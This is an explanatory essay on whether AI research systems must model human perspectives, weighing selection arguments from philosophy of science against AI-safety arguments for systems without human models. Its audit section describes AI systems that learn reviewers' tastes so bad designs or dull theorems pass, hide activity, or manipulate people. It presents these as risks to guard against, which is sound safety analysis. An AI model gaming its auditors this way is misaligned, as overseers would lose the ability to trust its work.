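# Whether AI systems must model human perspectives to produce valuable research

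## What is being claimed, and what it means for a machine to model people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out research as well as assist with it, proving theorems, proposing hypotheses, running computer experiments and writing up the results. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and Anthropic's Claude rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, observes that these systems were pursuing a fixed objective, whereas mathematicians also explore without one, choosing which questions to ask and which results deserve stating.

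Researchers disagree about whether a machine must model human perspectives to produce valuable research. Some hold that research is valuable only from a human point of view, so a system working on its own must represent what people care about. Others reply that people can set the goals, or that a result's value can be measured without reference to anyone. On their view, a strong research system could know very little about human beings.

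### Two claims that can come apart

The position that ties research to a human viewpoint contains two claims. The value claim is that how valuable a research result is depends on human interests or understanding. Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that trees do not prioritize climate research, bacteria do not wish to understand evolution, and science has no worth apart from the human values and needs that determine which problems it studies. The stronger representation claim is that a system must contain a model of people to produce valuable research. Gangloff makes this claim about mathematics, writing that an agent exploring without a fixed objective "must know what humans find interesting" to produce anything of value.

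Someone can accept the value claim and reject the representation claim. Tan, who ties science to human judgment, concludes that scientists should keep selecting and evaluating while AI takes over much of the production. That division of labour does not require the machine to represent anyone's interests. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reach a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly, and point out that somebody would still have to decide what to ask. Such an oracle could know nothing about human wishes and still be extremely useful. They add that people should choose the questions even if an AI could predict human values perfectly, just as a perfect election forecast would not replace the vote. Their reason concerns who has the authority to choose, while the representation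 claim is about what a machine can do.

Someone could also hold the opposite combination of views, thinking that the worth of a theorem has nothing to do with people but still expecting engineers to need models of people, because copying human judgment is the most practical way to get good judgment into a machine. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), a short essay by two AI safety researchers, allows that modelling humans may be the best route to good performance on some tasks.

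The "must" in the representation claim is worth disputing only if it applies to a system that picks out the valuable results in a reasonable time, with no person doing the picking. A program that lists every provable statement would eventually print every valuable theorem without any knowledge of people, but nobody on either side counts that as producing research. Most of the support for this version of the claim comes from the selection argument, which holds that there are endlessly many true statements and that the standards for choosing among them are human.

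### How present systems are built

Suppose someone asks a system to find useful theorems about graphs. A graph, in this branch of mathematics, is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Graph theorists study numbers that summarise a graph. One is the independence number, α, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. Another is the matching number, ν, the largest number of edges that share no vertex. In any graph with n vertices,

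α ≤ n − ν.

The bound α ≤ n − ν holds because every edge of the matching has at least one end outside any independent set, so at least ν vertices lie outside it. The weaker bounds α ≤ n − ν + 1 and α ≤ n − ν + 17 are therefore also theorems. There are infinitely many true statements about graphs, and almost all of them are as uninteresting as the last one.

An engineer who took on this request today would probably begin with a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This first stage of training is called pretraining. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists the pretraining data for one recent model as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and some text generated by other models. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour towards what they want, a stage called post-training.

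Post-training can use human opinion or do without it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Where an automatic check exists, developers can use a verifiable reward instead. A program runs the code or compares the answer with the known solution, then returns one for a pass and zero for a failure. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the main difficulty then shifts from noisy human ratings to finding rare correct answers in a huge space of wrong ones, and the reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

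Mathematics has an unusually strict check of this kind. A proof assistant is software in which a mathematician or a machine writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. The best known is Lean, which verifies every step with a small trusted program called the kernel. Its community library, Mathlib, holds over a million lines of formal mathematics. A language model can learn to write such proofs, and the kernel rejects the invalid ones. But the kernel accepts a valid proof of α ≤ n − ν + 17 just as it accepts one of the sharper statement, because it checks only correctness.

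A research agent, usually a language model running in a loop with access to tools, uses these parts over several stages of a project. According to *IdeaTaste* (2026), such agents can generate ideas, read prior work, run experiments and write the paper. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, for example, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) gave an agent one mathematics paper, tools for searching the literature and following citations, a computer terminal without internet access, a seven-dollar computing budget and an hour, and asked it for a single new conjecture. They chose conjecturing because no criterion settles whether a conjecture is worthwhile in the way a formal check can settle whether a proof is right.

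### Four senses of "modelling people"

A human model, broadly defined, is any part of an AI system that represents what people believe, want, notice or approve of, whether engineers built it in or the system learned it. Kumar and Garrabrant used the term mainly for models that draw on expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, but also for attempts to imitate other aspects of human thinking. Writers on AI and research use phrases like "modelling human perspectives" for four different things, and the graph-theory system could have any one of them without the others.

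Human information enters a system least deliberately when the system absorbs it from training text, without engineers adding a component for taste. A language model trained on thousands of graph theory papers has seen the independence number far more often than, say, the independence number plus seventeen. Its training text also includes introductions explaining why a bound matters and reviewers' complaints that another is routine. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used this absorbed information in *OMNI*. They asked general-purpose language models which tasks a game-playing agent should learn next, reasoning that the models had already picked up human notions of interest because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring. Absorption is hard to rule out completely because, as Kumar and Garrabrant note, even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers.

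A goal or problem chosen by people is different because the system need not represent the human interest behind it. A graph theorist might ask for a proof of a precise conjecture, or for the tightest upper bound on α that uses only certain quantities. Both objectives are human-independent, meaning that a program can check success without consulting anyone. The request reflects what the graph theorist wanted at the time, but it is a stretch to call it a model of her, because it gives the system no way to work out what else she would like.

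Such a goal can be quite open-ended. *AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) describes a program that generates its own conjectures about graphs, as inequalities of the kind above. To avoid what Pastorek calls an "avalanche of triviality", the program filters its conjectures by computation. It drops a candidate if some accepted bound is never weaker and sometimes tighter, which rules out the seventeen. It favours bounds in which the two sides are exactly equal for many known graphs. For linear inequalities, it also tests whether a candidate already follows from a library of 559 known relations. None of these filters predicts anybody's opinion. But people chose the 59 quantities that the program compares, the graphs it starts from and the filters themselves. One could even argue that the library of known relations is a crude model of what graph theorists already believe, so the boundary between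 modelling people and not modelling them is not perfectly sharp.

Engineers can deliberately build a human standard into a machine by training a model to predict human judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) trained a model to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, then used it as the judge while training another model to propose research ideas. For graphs, one would pair theorems that mathematicians cite, name or teach with theorems they ignore, and train a model to tell them apart. The system would then rank its own candidates by that model's score.

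A predictor like this can be very simple. Gangloff's version is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the length of a theorem's statement and the size of its proof, with the weights fitted to the theorems that Mathlib contributors and others have singled out. It counts as a human model because it represents a human judgment, even though it contains no representation of a mathematician.

An explicit model of human minds would supply that last ingredient. A graph-theory system with such a model would represent particular people or groups. It might represent that one specialist knows the literature on matchings but has never met a newer quantity, that another believes a certain conjecture is false and would be startled by a proof, and that a third could follow two pages of argument but would give up at twenty. It could then choose theorems by working out how readers would receive them.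 Judging interest might require something similar. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) reports a standard psychological account in which people find a thing interesting when it is both new and complex and they have the impression that they could understand it. What a reader could understand depends on the reader. However, Krenn and Champion hope to turn interest, surprise and understanding into computable objectives that apply to both human and artificial scientists, which would make these concepts less dependent on human minds in particular.

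Some work falls between predicting judgments and modeling minds. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) describes efforts to forecast discoveries and the researchers likely to make them. Such forecasts represent individual scientists, even if only as authors with a record of past topics.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed treating human modelling as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, in a conversation with Garrabrant transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He suggested that the amount depends mostly on the task people want the system to do, and less on where its training feedback comes from. A physics problem requires little human modelling, and a marketing campaign requires a great deal. Finding useful theorems about graphs is harder to place. Proving a given statement is similar to solving a physics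 problem, but judging which theorems are useful requires somewhat more modelling of people.

The representation claim therefore has several versions, depending on which of these things a system is supposed to need. The weakest version requires only some absorbed human information. Every research agent that runs on a language model already has this, so its successes cannot show whether the information was necessary. A stronger version requires a learned predictor of judgment, and the strongest requires an explicit model of minds. If goals chosen by people are enough, all these versions are false, but the value claim is unaffected.

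### Why the answer matters

Whether AI systems must model people affects how far research can be automated. *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark for the judgment of research agents, describes a goal of agents that work around the clock, on many projects in parallel, and produce publishable work. Human scientists currently diagnose the errors and steer experiments back towards the research question, which limits how many projects each scientist can supervise. If a system can do valuable work without modelling people, engineers can remove much of that limit by writing better objectives and better automatic checks. If it cannot, they must either get human judgment into the system or accept that research will move no faster than people can choose problems and sift results. Gangloff already sees the difficulty of sifting results in mathematics, where agents generate conjectures and lemmas faster than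 anyone can read them.

The other consequence concerns safety. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a system with a good psychological model of people could use it to deceive them, and they would like to see more work on systems without such a model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one such design, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics problems, and inspect it to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. The graph-theory system would be a natural candidate for this design. If the representation claim is right, however, the system might not be able to tell a useful theorem from a useless one without any knowledge of graph theorists.

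## The argument that valuable research needs a human viewpoint

A program that adds one to a known bound, over and over, will never run out of true theorems, and hardly anyone would want them. The selection argument builds on this observation. Its steps are:

1. There are endlessly many true statements, and far more possible experiments than anyone could run.
2. Almost none of them are worth having, so research has to select.
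3. Truth cannot guide the selection, because the worthless statements are true as well.
4. The standards that do guide it come from human interests, needs and ways of understanding.
5. Therefore the value of a research result depends on people (the value claim).
6. Therefore a system that produces valuable research must itself model people (the representation claim).

Scientists and philosophers have argued for the steps before the value claim for more than a century. The last step, the value claim itself, is newer, and it is easy to accept without noticing that it is separate.

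### Poincaré, Kitcher and Wolfram on what to study

In *The Foundations of Science*, a collection that includes his *Science and Method* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré treated the choice of facts as the first problem of scientific method. He was answering Tolstoy, who held that since nobody can know all the facts, scientists should pursue those of practical and moral use. Poincaré agreed that scientists must choose, but he thought the best facts are those that can be used many times because they are likely to recur, which is why scientists look for simple facts and general laws. He argued similarly in *L'Invention Mathématique* that "Invention is discernment, choice," since anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but most of the combinations are of no interest.

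Poincaré's account better supports the claim that researchers must be selective than the claim that their standards for selecting are human. He favored facts that are likely to recur, and whether a fact recurs depends mostly on the world. He also believed that a sense of beauty guides mathematicians, which sounds more like a human standard, but he trusted that sense because he thought it led them to the useful combinations.

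The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended the human origin of the standards much more directly in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). Kitcher accepts that scientific statements are true or false whatever anyone wants, but denies that the world also determines which truths are significant. He compares science to maps. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, but what belongs on it depends on what its users are trying to do, and no single map would serve every purpose. As Heidari and Mohseni summarise his position, the people affected by research settle what is significant by deliberating together. On this account, significance depends partly on the deliberation itself, which might change people's preferences. A machine that recorded everyone's present preferences would therefore not yet have the standard.

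In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram (2024) applied the argument to machines and carried out some of its hypothetical enumeration. He started from typical axioms for logic and derived everything that follows in two steps, which produced a vast number of mostly pedantic theorems. Logic textbooks typically name two of them, the idempotence laws, which say that "p and p" and "p or p" both amount to p. He found a similar pattern in chemistry with alkanes, molecules in which hydrogen surrounds a chain or branching tree of carbon atoms. There are 159 possible alkanes with eleven carbons, and at least 42 were missing from every registry he checked. Some alkanes are familiar because they occur in petroleum or living things. An artificial one usually attracts attention only if its properties fit into existing knowledge and technology.

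Wolfram concludes that a civilisation's choices make things interesting, and that no AI could discover what is interesting before those choices are made. He answers the objection that an AI might know enough psychology to predict what people would like. His answer relies on computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running every step. What people will come to value depends on concepts they have not yet formed, so in his view they cannot know what they will like until they form those concepts.

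If Wolfram is right about this, the value claim is stronger, but the case for building a model of humans into the machine is weaker, because such a model would help little in new territory, where a research system most needs guidance. However, irreducibility only rules out a general shortcut to the exact outcome, so useful guesses could still be possible. Wolfram expects language models to do reasonably well close to existing science, for instance by identifying a phenomenon that researchers have studied in one system but never looked for in another.

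Wolfram's essay also contains an example that fits poorly with the premise that the standards are human. He listed the theorems of logic from the simplest upwards and marked each one that does not follow from those before it. The marked theorems were almost exactly the ones that textbooks name. A program could apply this test without any information about logicians. Wolfram stresses that basic logic is an unusually constrained case, and he knew the textbook names when he made the comparison. Even so, the choice of which theorems to name looked like a matter of human history, and in this case it followed a pattern in the theorems themselves.

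### What it costs to choose ten theorems

A little arithmetic makes the argument more precise. Suppose that a program lists a million valid theorems and mathematicians keep ten. They have kept one in 100,000. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6,

so each kept theorem carries about 17 bits of selection. It would take about 17 well-chosen questions to narrow 100,000 candidates down to one. A proof assistant answers none of them, because every theorem on the list passes its check. A program with no other standard would have to pick at random, and would find a keeper once in 100,000 tries. The bits must come from somewhere.

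The machine need not supply them, because the mathematicians could do so by reading the list. There are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten theorems from a million, so specifying which ten they chose takes only about 178 bits, roughly as much as 22 typed characters. But reading a million theorems at a minute each would take one mathematician more than eight working years.

A filter can do part of the selection. If a program discards 999,000 of the theorems by some mechanical test without losing any of the ten worth keeping, it supplies log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, for each of those ten. The mathematicians supply the remaining log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and their reading time falls from eight years to about 17 hours.

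A filter that does so much selecting need not contain much information about mathematicians. The bits measure how far a test narrows the list, and a very short test can narrow it enormously. Wolfram's search for the simplest axiom system for logic is an example. The simplest known system had used nine operations. He had a computer go through the possibilities systematically, and it found a single axiom with six, which he then proved correct by automated theorem proving. A person had to care about short axioms, but the instruction to find the shortest one fits in a sentence, and a program can follow it without any information about why people care.

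The ten kept theorems might instead have nothing in common except that certain people happened to like them. No short test would then pick them out, and a machine could recover the choice only from the people themselves or from records of what they liked. So the bits example leaves open how much of the human choice follows patterns that a program can compute from the theorems alone, which is the question that matters for the representation claim.

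In practice, the selection left for a person is usually much less severe. *The AI Scientist*, a system from the company Sakana AI, takes a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. According to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Sakana's approach required researchers to pick 3 promising ideas from 40 that the system had generated, which is under 4 bits of selection per idea. But a language model trained on human writing had proposed the 40, rather than drawing them at random from all possible ideas, so most of the narrowing took place before anyone looked. Some of that narrowing surely drew on what the model had absorbed about human research, though we can't tell how much from a ratio like 3 in 40.

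### Solving a problem and finding one

Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, put the selection argument in terms of easy and hard problems. In the easy problem, scientists have already chosen the inputs, the outputs and a way to score an answer, and a machine searches for the best answer, though this may take extraordinary engineering. The hard problem is to come up with the problem in the first place. Before any pattern-finder can start, something has to determine which patterns are "interesting, important, and useful".

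Their best illustration is STAHLp, a program from the 1980s that rediscovered the role of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists knew that mercury turns into a powder, its calx, when heated. They believed that it gave off a substance called phlogiston in the process. The programmers gave STAHLp two beliefs:

- Mercury consists of calx and phlogiston.
- Calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

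Substituting one into the other makes calx consist of itself, phlogiston and the gas. Cancelling the calx leaves phlogiston and the gas on one side of the equation and nothing on the other. STAHLp treats this as an error, lists possible repairs and picks the one that changes the fewest other beliefs. That repair adds the gas, which is oxygen, to the mercury side of the original belief.

Battleday and Gershman object that the programmers had already done the difficult part. Chemists in continental Europe did not think air could combine chemically with other substances, so they could not have proposed "oxygen" as an answer. Many people thought substances could dissipate into nothing, so they would not have seen an equation with an empty side as a contradiction. The programmers also chose two statements from many conflicting observations, including evidence that some metals gained no weight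 when heated. Before there was an equation to balance, Antoine Lavoisier had to decide that air belonged in chemistry and then weigh everything before and after a reaction.

They make similar points about two later systems. AI Feynman can recover the law of gravitation from a table of numbers, but the table already has columns for the masses, the positions and the gravitational constant. AlphaFold2 cut the average error in predicted protein structures from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres. Its designers achieved this partly by asking only what shape a protein ends up in, which suited the available data, instead of how it folds over time, which biologists had wanted to know.

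Battleday and Gershman argue that building an AI scientist means shaping its "tastes, style, and preferences" as well as its ability to solve problems. They compare this to how a good adviser teaches graduate students which problems matter and which explanations count. Their position comes close to the representation claim. They reason that scientists draw on sociological, aesthetic and practical considerations when they specify a problem, so without these considerations there would be no technical problem to solve.

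Their case studies support a weaker conclusion. In all three, people supplied information from outside the search that shaped the problem, but much of it was about chemistry, physics and proteins. Battleday and Gershman themselves say that science has a clear high-level objective, which is to account for more data with its theories. Lavoisier's reframing of combustion did well by that measure. A machine that could revise its own concepts, and score each revision by how much it explained, might conceivably have followed the same path without knowing what chemists liked. Deciding which data to account for would be harder for such a machine. Chemists before Lavoisier had recorded colours, tastes and smells as well as weights, and a theory of smells would also have accounted for data.

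They also wrote in 2024 that only humans could solve the hard problem. Research agents have since begun to propose their own conjectures and experiments, which weakens that claim. But most of these agents were trained on so much human writing that their work settles little about whether machines need a human viewpoint.

### Scarce attention and accountable choices

Tan's essay arguing that science has no worth apart from human values also makes the selection argument in economic terms. Tan treats science as a problem of allocating resources, whereas many people in AI treat it as a problem of intelligence, in which smarter systems produce more breakthroughs. If AI systems wrote millions of papers, some might contain real breakthroughs that no scientist had time to notice. Laboratory experiments and fieldwork would cost as much as before, and there would be many more hypotheses to test. Funders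 would still have to choose proposals, and scientists would still have to choose hypotheses, experiments and what to read. An apparently clear goal such as curing cancer does not remove the problem, because nobody can run every possible clinical trial.

Tan calls these choices social and value-laden. He proposes a division of labour in which selectors decide where effort goes and evaluators gather the information for those decisions. He helped build IdeaHub, a website where researchers rate and discuss ideas from both people and machines. In November 2025 he shared the announcement of a weekly competition in which the site's users would choose three ideas and AI agents would run the experiments. The agents need to understand a chosen idea well enough to test it, but they do not need to understand why people preferred it.

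Tan would leave the judgment with people because nobody could hold AI accountable for these choices, though he allows that it may become effective at some of them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an AI system cannot at present lose its job or its licence, go to prison or pay compensation to those it harms. The same review warns that putting a nominal human approver at the end of an automated process can create only the illusion of accountability.

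Accountability is a serious reason to keep people in charge, but it gives little support to the claim that a machine must model them. The head of a laboratory is accountable for choices that students and software make. A funder could likewise be accountable for an allocation that a machine proposed, provided that someone had really examined it. If accountability requires people to make the important choices themselves, the machine has less need to represent their standards.

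Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman reach a position like Tan's in their contribution to *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023). Judgments of interest and significance depend partly on evidence, they write, but also on cultural and historical sensibilities that change over time. They would not hand these judgments to AI, however capable it became. They distinguish aligning a system with the views people hold now from letting it govern how those views evolve. A year later, Gershman and Battleday argued for AI scientists with tastes of their own. The two positions are compatible, since a machine may need tastes to choose problems even if people should keep the final say.

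### The missing premise

The value of a room's temperature depends on human comfort, but a thermostat contains no model of comfort. It compares the room's temperature with a setting that a person chose. Anyone who argues that AI systems must model human perspectives because the value of research depends on them has to show that people cannot set the target for research in the same way.

One possible reason is that no person is available to choose. Machines already produce research faster than people can absorb it. Nathan DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. Reviewing, correcting and absorbing the results then became the bottleneck. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise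 predicts that candidate findings will arrive far faster than the present review system can handle.

People can still help select research when their attention is scarce. The OpenAI model worked on existing problems, so people had already done some of the selecting. They can also choose among summaries, or among the results that pass a filter. How much this helps is disputed. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that automation makes papers easier to produce but doesn't make it easier to decide whether a question matters. DeBardeleben takes seriously the objection that capable agents should make selection easier too, since selecting involves reasoning. He argues that the lasting shortage is of things reasoning cannot supply, such as measurements nobody has made and the authority of institutions. The filter example supports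 DeBardeleben on the effort of sifting, since a mechanical test saved eight years of reading, but it doesn't help with the final choice among the remaining theorems.

The other candidate is that choices come up too often during the search for a person to make them. Poincaré, drawing on his own work, wrote that to invent is to choose, but he immediately qualified the remark because it suggests a buyer looking over samples one after another (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2012). There are far too many samples for that, and he thought that most useless combinations never come to the inventor's mind. A proof search that considers ten possible moves at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ paths to choose from. DeBardeleben describes the same difficulty in research agents, which must decide where to direct their next piece of generated text, tool use or simulation.

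But frequent choices do not necessarily require a human standard. Most choices within a search matter because of what they lead to. A lemma is worth proving if it helps prove the requested theorem, and whether it helps is a mathematical question. Wolfram points out that once people have set an objective, the steps towards it need not interest anyone. DeBardeleben suggests judging an agent's next move by plausibility, cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. A simulation may deserve priority because it settles a large branch of later work, even if its own result is worth little. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a system that divides a limited budget among research directions on similar principles, and it reports competitive results with fewer complete research attempts. It also says that applying the method to other kinds of task would require reliable feedback.

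The argument from frequent choices works best where there is no fixed goal to give feedback, or where the goal changes as the work goes on. Battleday and Gershman describe real science as work of this kind, in which researchers often discover halfway through that they are solving the wrong problem and redefine it. A machine that did this a hundred times a day could not wait for a person to approve each new version. Heidari and Mohseni, who want people to direct research, allow machines to make many routine choices as long as people set the standards and keep real authority to reject the results. Under that arrangement, the machine has to apply a human standard by itself between reviews.

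Even here, the representation claim follows only if people can neither make the choices themselves nor write down in advance a test that makes them well enough. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* gives one reason to doubt such tests, warning that automated selection may favour problems that are cheap, easy to measure or likely to give positive results, and neglect uncertain or long-term work. Wolfram's test for logic theorems counts in their favour, as does Krenn and Champion's hope that interest and surprise can become computable objectives.

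If written tests fail, the machine needs some information about human judgment, but a learned predictor might be enough. The case for an explicit model of minds also requires that the value of a result depend on what particular people know or believe, in ways that such a predictor would miss. Wolfram's complaint that networks trained on the existing literature look for more of the same may not support this premise. A perfect model of today's mathematicians would have a similar weakness, because they do not yet have the concepts that would make an unfamiliar theorem interesting to them.

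## The argument that a research system can do without a model of people

The most developed case for research systems that know little about people comes from AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant explain in detail why they worry that a system could use its understanding of people to deceive them. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle nearly any intellectual task, but most of its reasoning also applies to a research agent.

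### Audits, bugs and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AGI to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first test it on made-up cities, then on stranger ones, and each time it returns a reasonable-looking design with supporting figures and arguments. They must then decide, using only their own judgment, whether to use it for the real city. If the AGI knows a lot about transport but nothing about its operators, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If it also models what they approve of, it may have found a bad design that appeals to them. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want an independent audit, in which the system's output contains as little information as possible about the judgment used to assess it.

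Some invented numbers show how much independence could matter. Suppose 20 of every 100 designs from one system are good, and the auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so an approved design is good 69% of the time. A second system has learned the auditors' taste and makes its bad designs so presentable that 60% of them pass. The auditors then approve 18 good designs and 48 bad ones, so an approved design is good only 27% of the time. Knowing what people like might also help the second system produce better designs, but its share of good designs would have to rise from 20% to 60% for the auditors' approval to be as reliable as it was with the first system.

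The argument matters less where something other than human judgment checks the results. Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter how well the system understands mathematicians. But a persuasive introduction could still lead a referee to accept a dull theorem, and a research agent that had learned what referees like could write one for every paper.

The value of a theorem can depend entirely on people and still differ from their first impression of it. Someone who accepts the value claim might object that there is no difference between a theorem that looks interesting to people and one that is interesting. But Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures used to measure it, such as asking for approval after a quick look. For example, a referee who praises a theorem may realize days later that it restates a known result.

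Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. If the operators reject an odd design, rework the system and try again, they gradually select for systems that pass the audit. A laboratory does the same thing when it keeps adjusting a research agent until reviewers like its papers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts once per version of the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval every time it produces a design. They compare the difference to that between a student who learns the material and one who studies past tests. As the second student's score rises, it becomes a poorer measure of how well they know the subject.

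Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, a system meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, while a system meant to satisfy human preferences will work towards whatever people most dislike. A system that cares about human values also gives outsiders something to threaten. And if a faulty system tries to hide its activity or break into other computers, a good psychological model will help it predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They add two more speculative dangers. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system built to predict goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think this is only slightly more likely than in other systems.

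By the time of his 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, Garrabrant had shifted his emphasis to what an inspector could detect inside a system. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a model that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a model that thinks about people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

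These arguments are strongest against explicit models of minds and the broad knowledge of people that language models absorb from text, and much weaker against a small predictor of human judgment. It is hard to see, for instance, how anyone could manipulate a mathematician with Gangloff's weighted sum of theorem features. If such simple predictors are good enough, a research system might get some of the benefit of human taste with very little of the risk.

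### Finding work for a machine that knows nothing about people

The most basic difficulty that Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge is making such a system useful. A system that could prove any provable theorem, or manufacture any object atom by atom, would still have no information about which theorems or objects people needed. Someone would have to turn human needs into precise tasks that make no reference to people, either unaided or with the help of other systems that also lack human models. This may be impossible for some tasks. For example, a transit system exists to carry passengers, so even a careful description of the problem contains a good deal of information about how people live.

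A related difficulty is that written objectives usually leave out something people care about. This happens easily even with graphs. Imagine that a graph theorist asks for the tightest upper bound on the independence number α, and that the quantities she allows include the vertex cover number τ, the smallest number of vertices that together touch every edge. A program would soon return

α ≤ n − τ.

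No bound could be tighter, because the two sides are equal for every graph. A set of vertices has no edges inside it exactly when the remaining vertices touch every edge, so the vertices outside a smallest vertex cover form a largest independent set. But this also makes the bound useless to her, because finding τ is the same problem as finding α. She could fix the request by allowing only quantities that a computer can calculate quickly. That would include the matching number ν and exclude τ, for which no fast method is known. The new request is still human-independent, but she thought of it only after seeing what was wrong with the first answer.

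Kumar and Garrabrant point out that nobody knows how to automate the step from a vague wish to a correct specification without modelling the person who has the wish. They add that copying human abilities to improve performance may also bring information about human preferences into the system. They don't consider their arguments decisive. They advise developers to decide early whether human modelling is worth doing, because it should be either done very well or avoided altogether.

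STEM AI, the design that Hubinger discusses, avoids much of the usefulness problem by relying on tasks whose worth is already clear, such as protein folding and nanotechnology. He thinks that solving such problems could bring larger economic benefits than any other kind of advanced AI, and could help to cure major illnesses. The system would not need to work out why people want those cures.

Hubinger is less confident that the design would be safe. A model that reasoned only about its scientific problems might still build a second model that reasoned about the outside world. He also thinks the best possible STEM AI, if training ever reached it, would probably have goals that conflict with human ones. Developers would have to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or limit any such search to the immediate answer. He hopes both would be easier in a model that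 does not represent people, since modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent itself.

The design also excludes whole fields of research. Hubinger emphasises that a STEM AI could not help align other AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on never thinking about people. It might even make matters worse by speeding up technology, including AI development, without matching progress in alignment. The same restriction would rule out economics, psychology and any part of medicine that depends on how patients feel.

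These exclusions matter more for the machine's usefulness than for the representation claim. If the claim is that valuable research always requires a model of people, a single field in which a STEM AI did valuable work would be a counterexample. Defenders could limit the claim to some fields, or say that the people who picked the field had done the part of the research that needed a human viewpoint.

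### Whether a machine can learn to reason without people

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant suggested that engineers might be able to build a system that does superhuman scientific work without modelling people, and that such a system might be safer than the alternatives. He saw a small chance that it would be enough to "save the world", meaning get humanity past the dangers of advanced AI. In an example he called silly, he described having the system invent brain-scanning technology and a supercomputer the size of Jupiter, on which careful simulated people could work out what to do next.

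Only the possibility of such a system is relevant to the representation claim. Shah immediately accepted that superhuman scientific work without human models was almost certainly possible in some cases, and gave the protein-structure program AlphaFold as an example. But he thought it unlikely that a system could be trained to reason well about science in general without learning from people. Without human examples of reasoning, developers would need something like evolution, which tries enormous numbers of variations and keeps what works. Shah thought learning from people was so much easier that it would be the best approach in most cases.

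Garrabrant was less sure that AI systems have much to learn from people. He suggested that engineers could draw on theories of ideal decision-making without giving the system records of human behaviour. Shah disagreed but said he was not confident either way.

As Shah expected, developers have mostly built today's research agents on language models trained on human writing. This is good evidence that learning from people is cheaper than the alternative, but much weaker evidence that a machine must do so, because developers would have made the same choice if the alternative merely cost ten times as much.

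A system can also learn from people how to reason without learning much about them. Garrabrant made this point about iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed way of training AI in which people break a hard question into easier ones and answer them with an AI model's help. Developers train a new model to imitate the result, then repeat the process with the new model as the helper. If the method works as intended, Garrabrant said, it should solve physics problems about equally well with "well-intentioned aliens" in place of the people. The people contribute their skill at breaking problems down, which may not be an especially human skill.

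A listener objected that the aliens would not understand English. Garrabrant replied that the system could get facts about language and society separately from its problem-solving skill. He found this separation harder to describe for social questions than for physics, and added that he might be wrong. If he is right about physics, a system's training on human data is weaker evidence that it models people than it may seem. A student can learn proof by contradiction from Euclid without learning much about Greeks. But the aliens in Garrabrant's example still receive their question from someone, and they might not have chosen it themselves.

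Shah thinks that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task, but he came to agree during the conversation that it also depends on what the trainers reward. Trainers can reward a result, such as a correct prediction in physics, which may have very little to do with people. They can also reward the process by grading the steps that led to the result. No known standard for good steps is independent of people, so the graders' own standards get into the system. Shah guessed that grading the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he admitted making up the number. Grading the process would hardly matter in a marketing system, because the task is already full of information about people.

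In theorem proving, a developer can reward a system whenever a proof checker accepts its proof, or can ask mathematicians to mark each step as promising or clumsy. The marks might speed up learning considerably, but a system trained on them would also learn what mathematicians consider clumsy.

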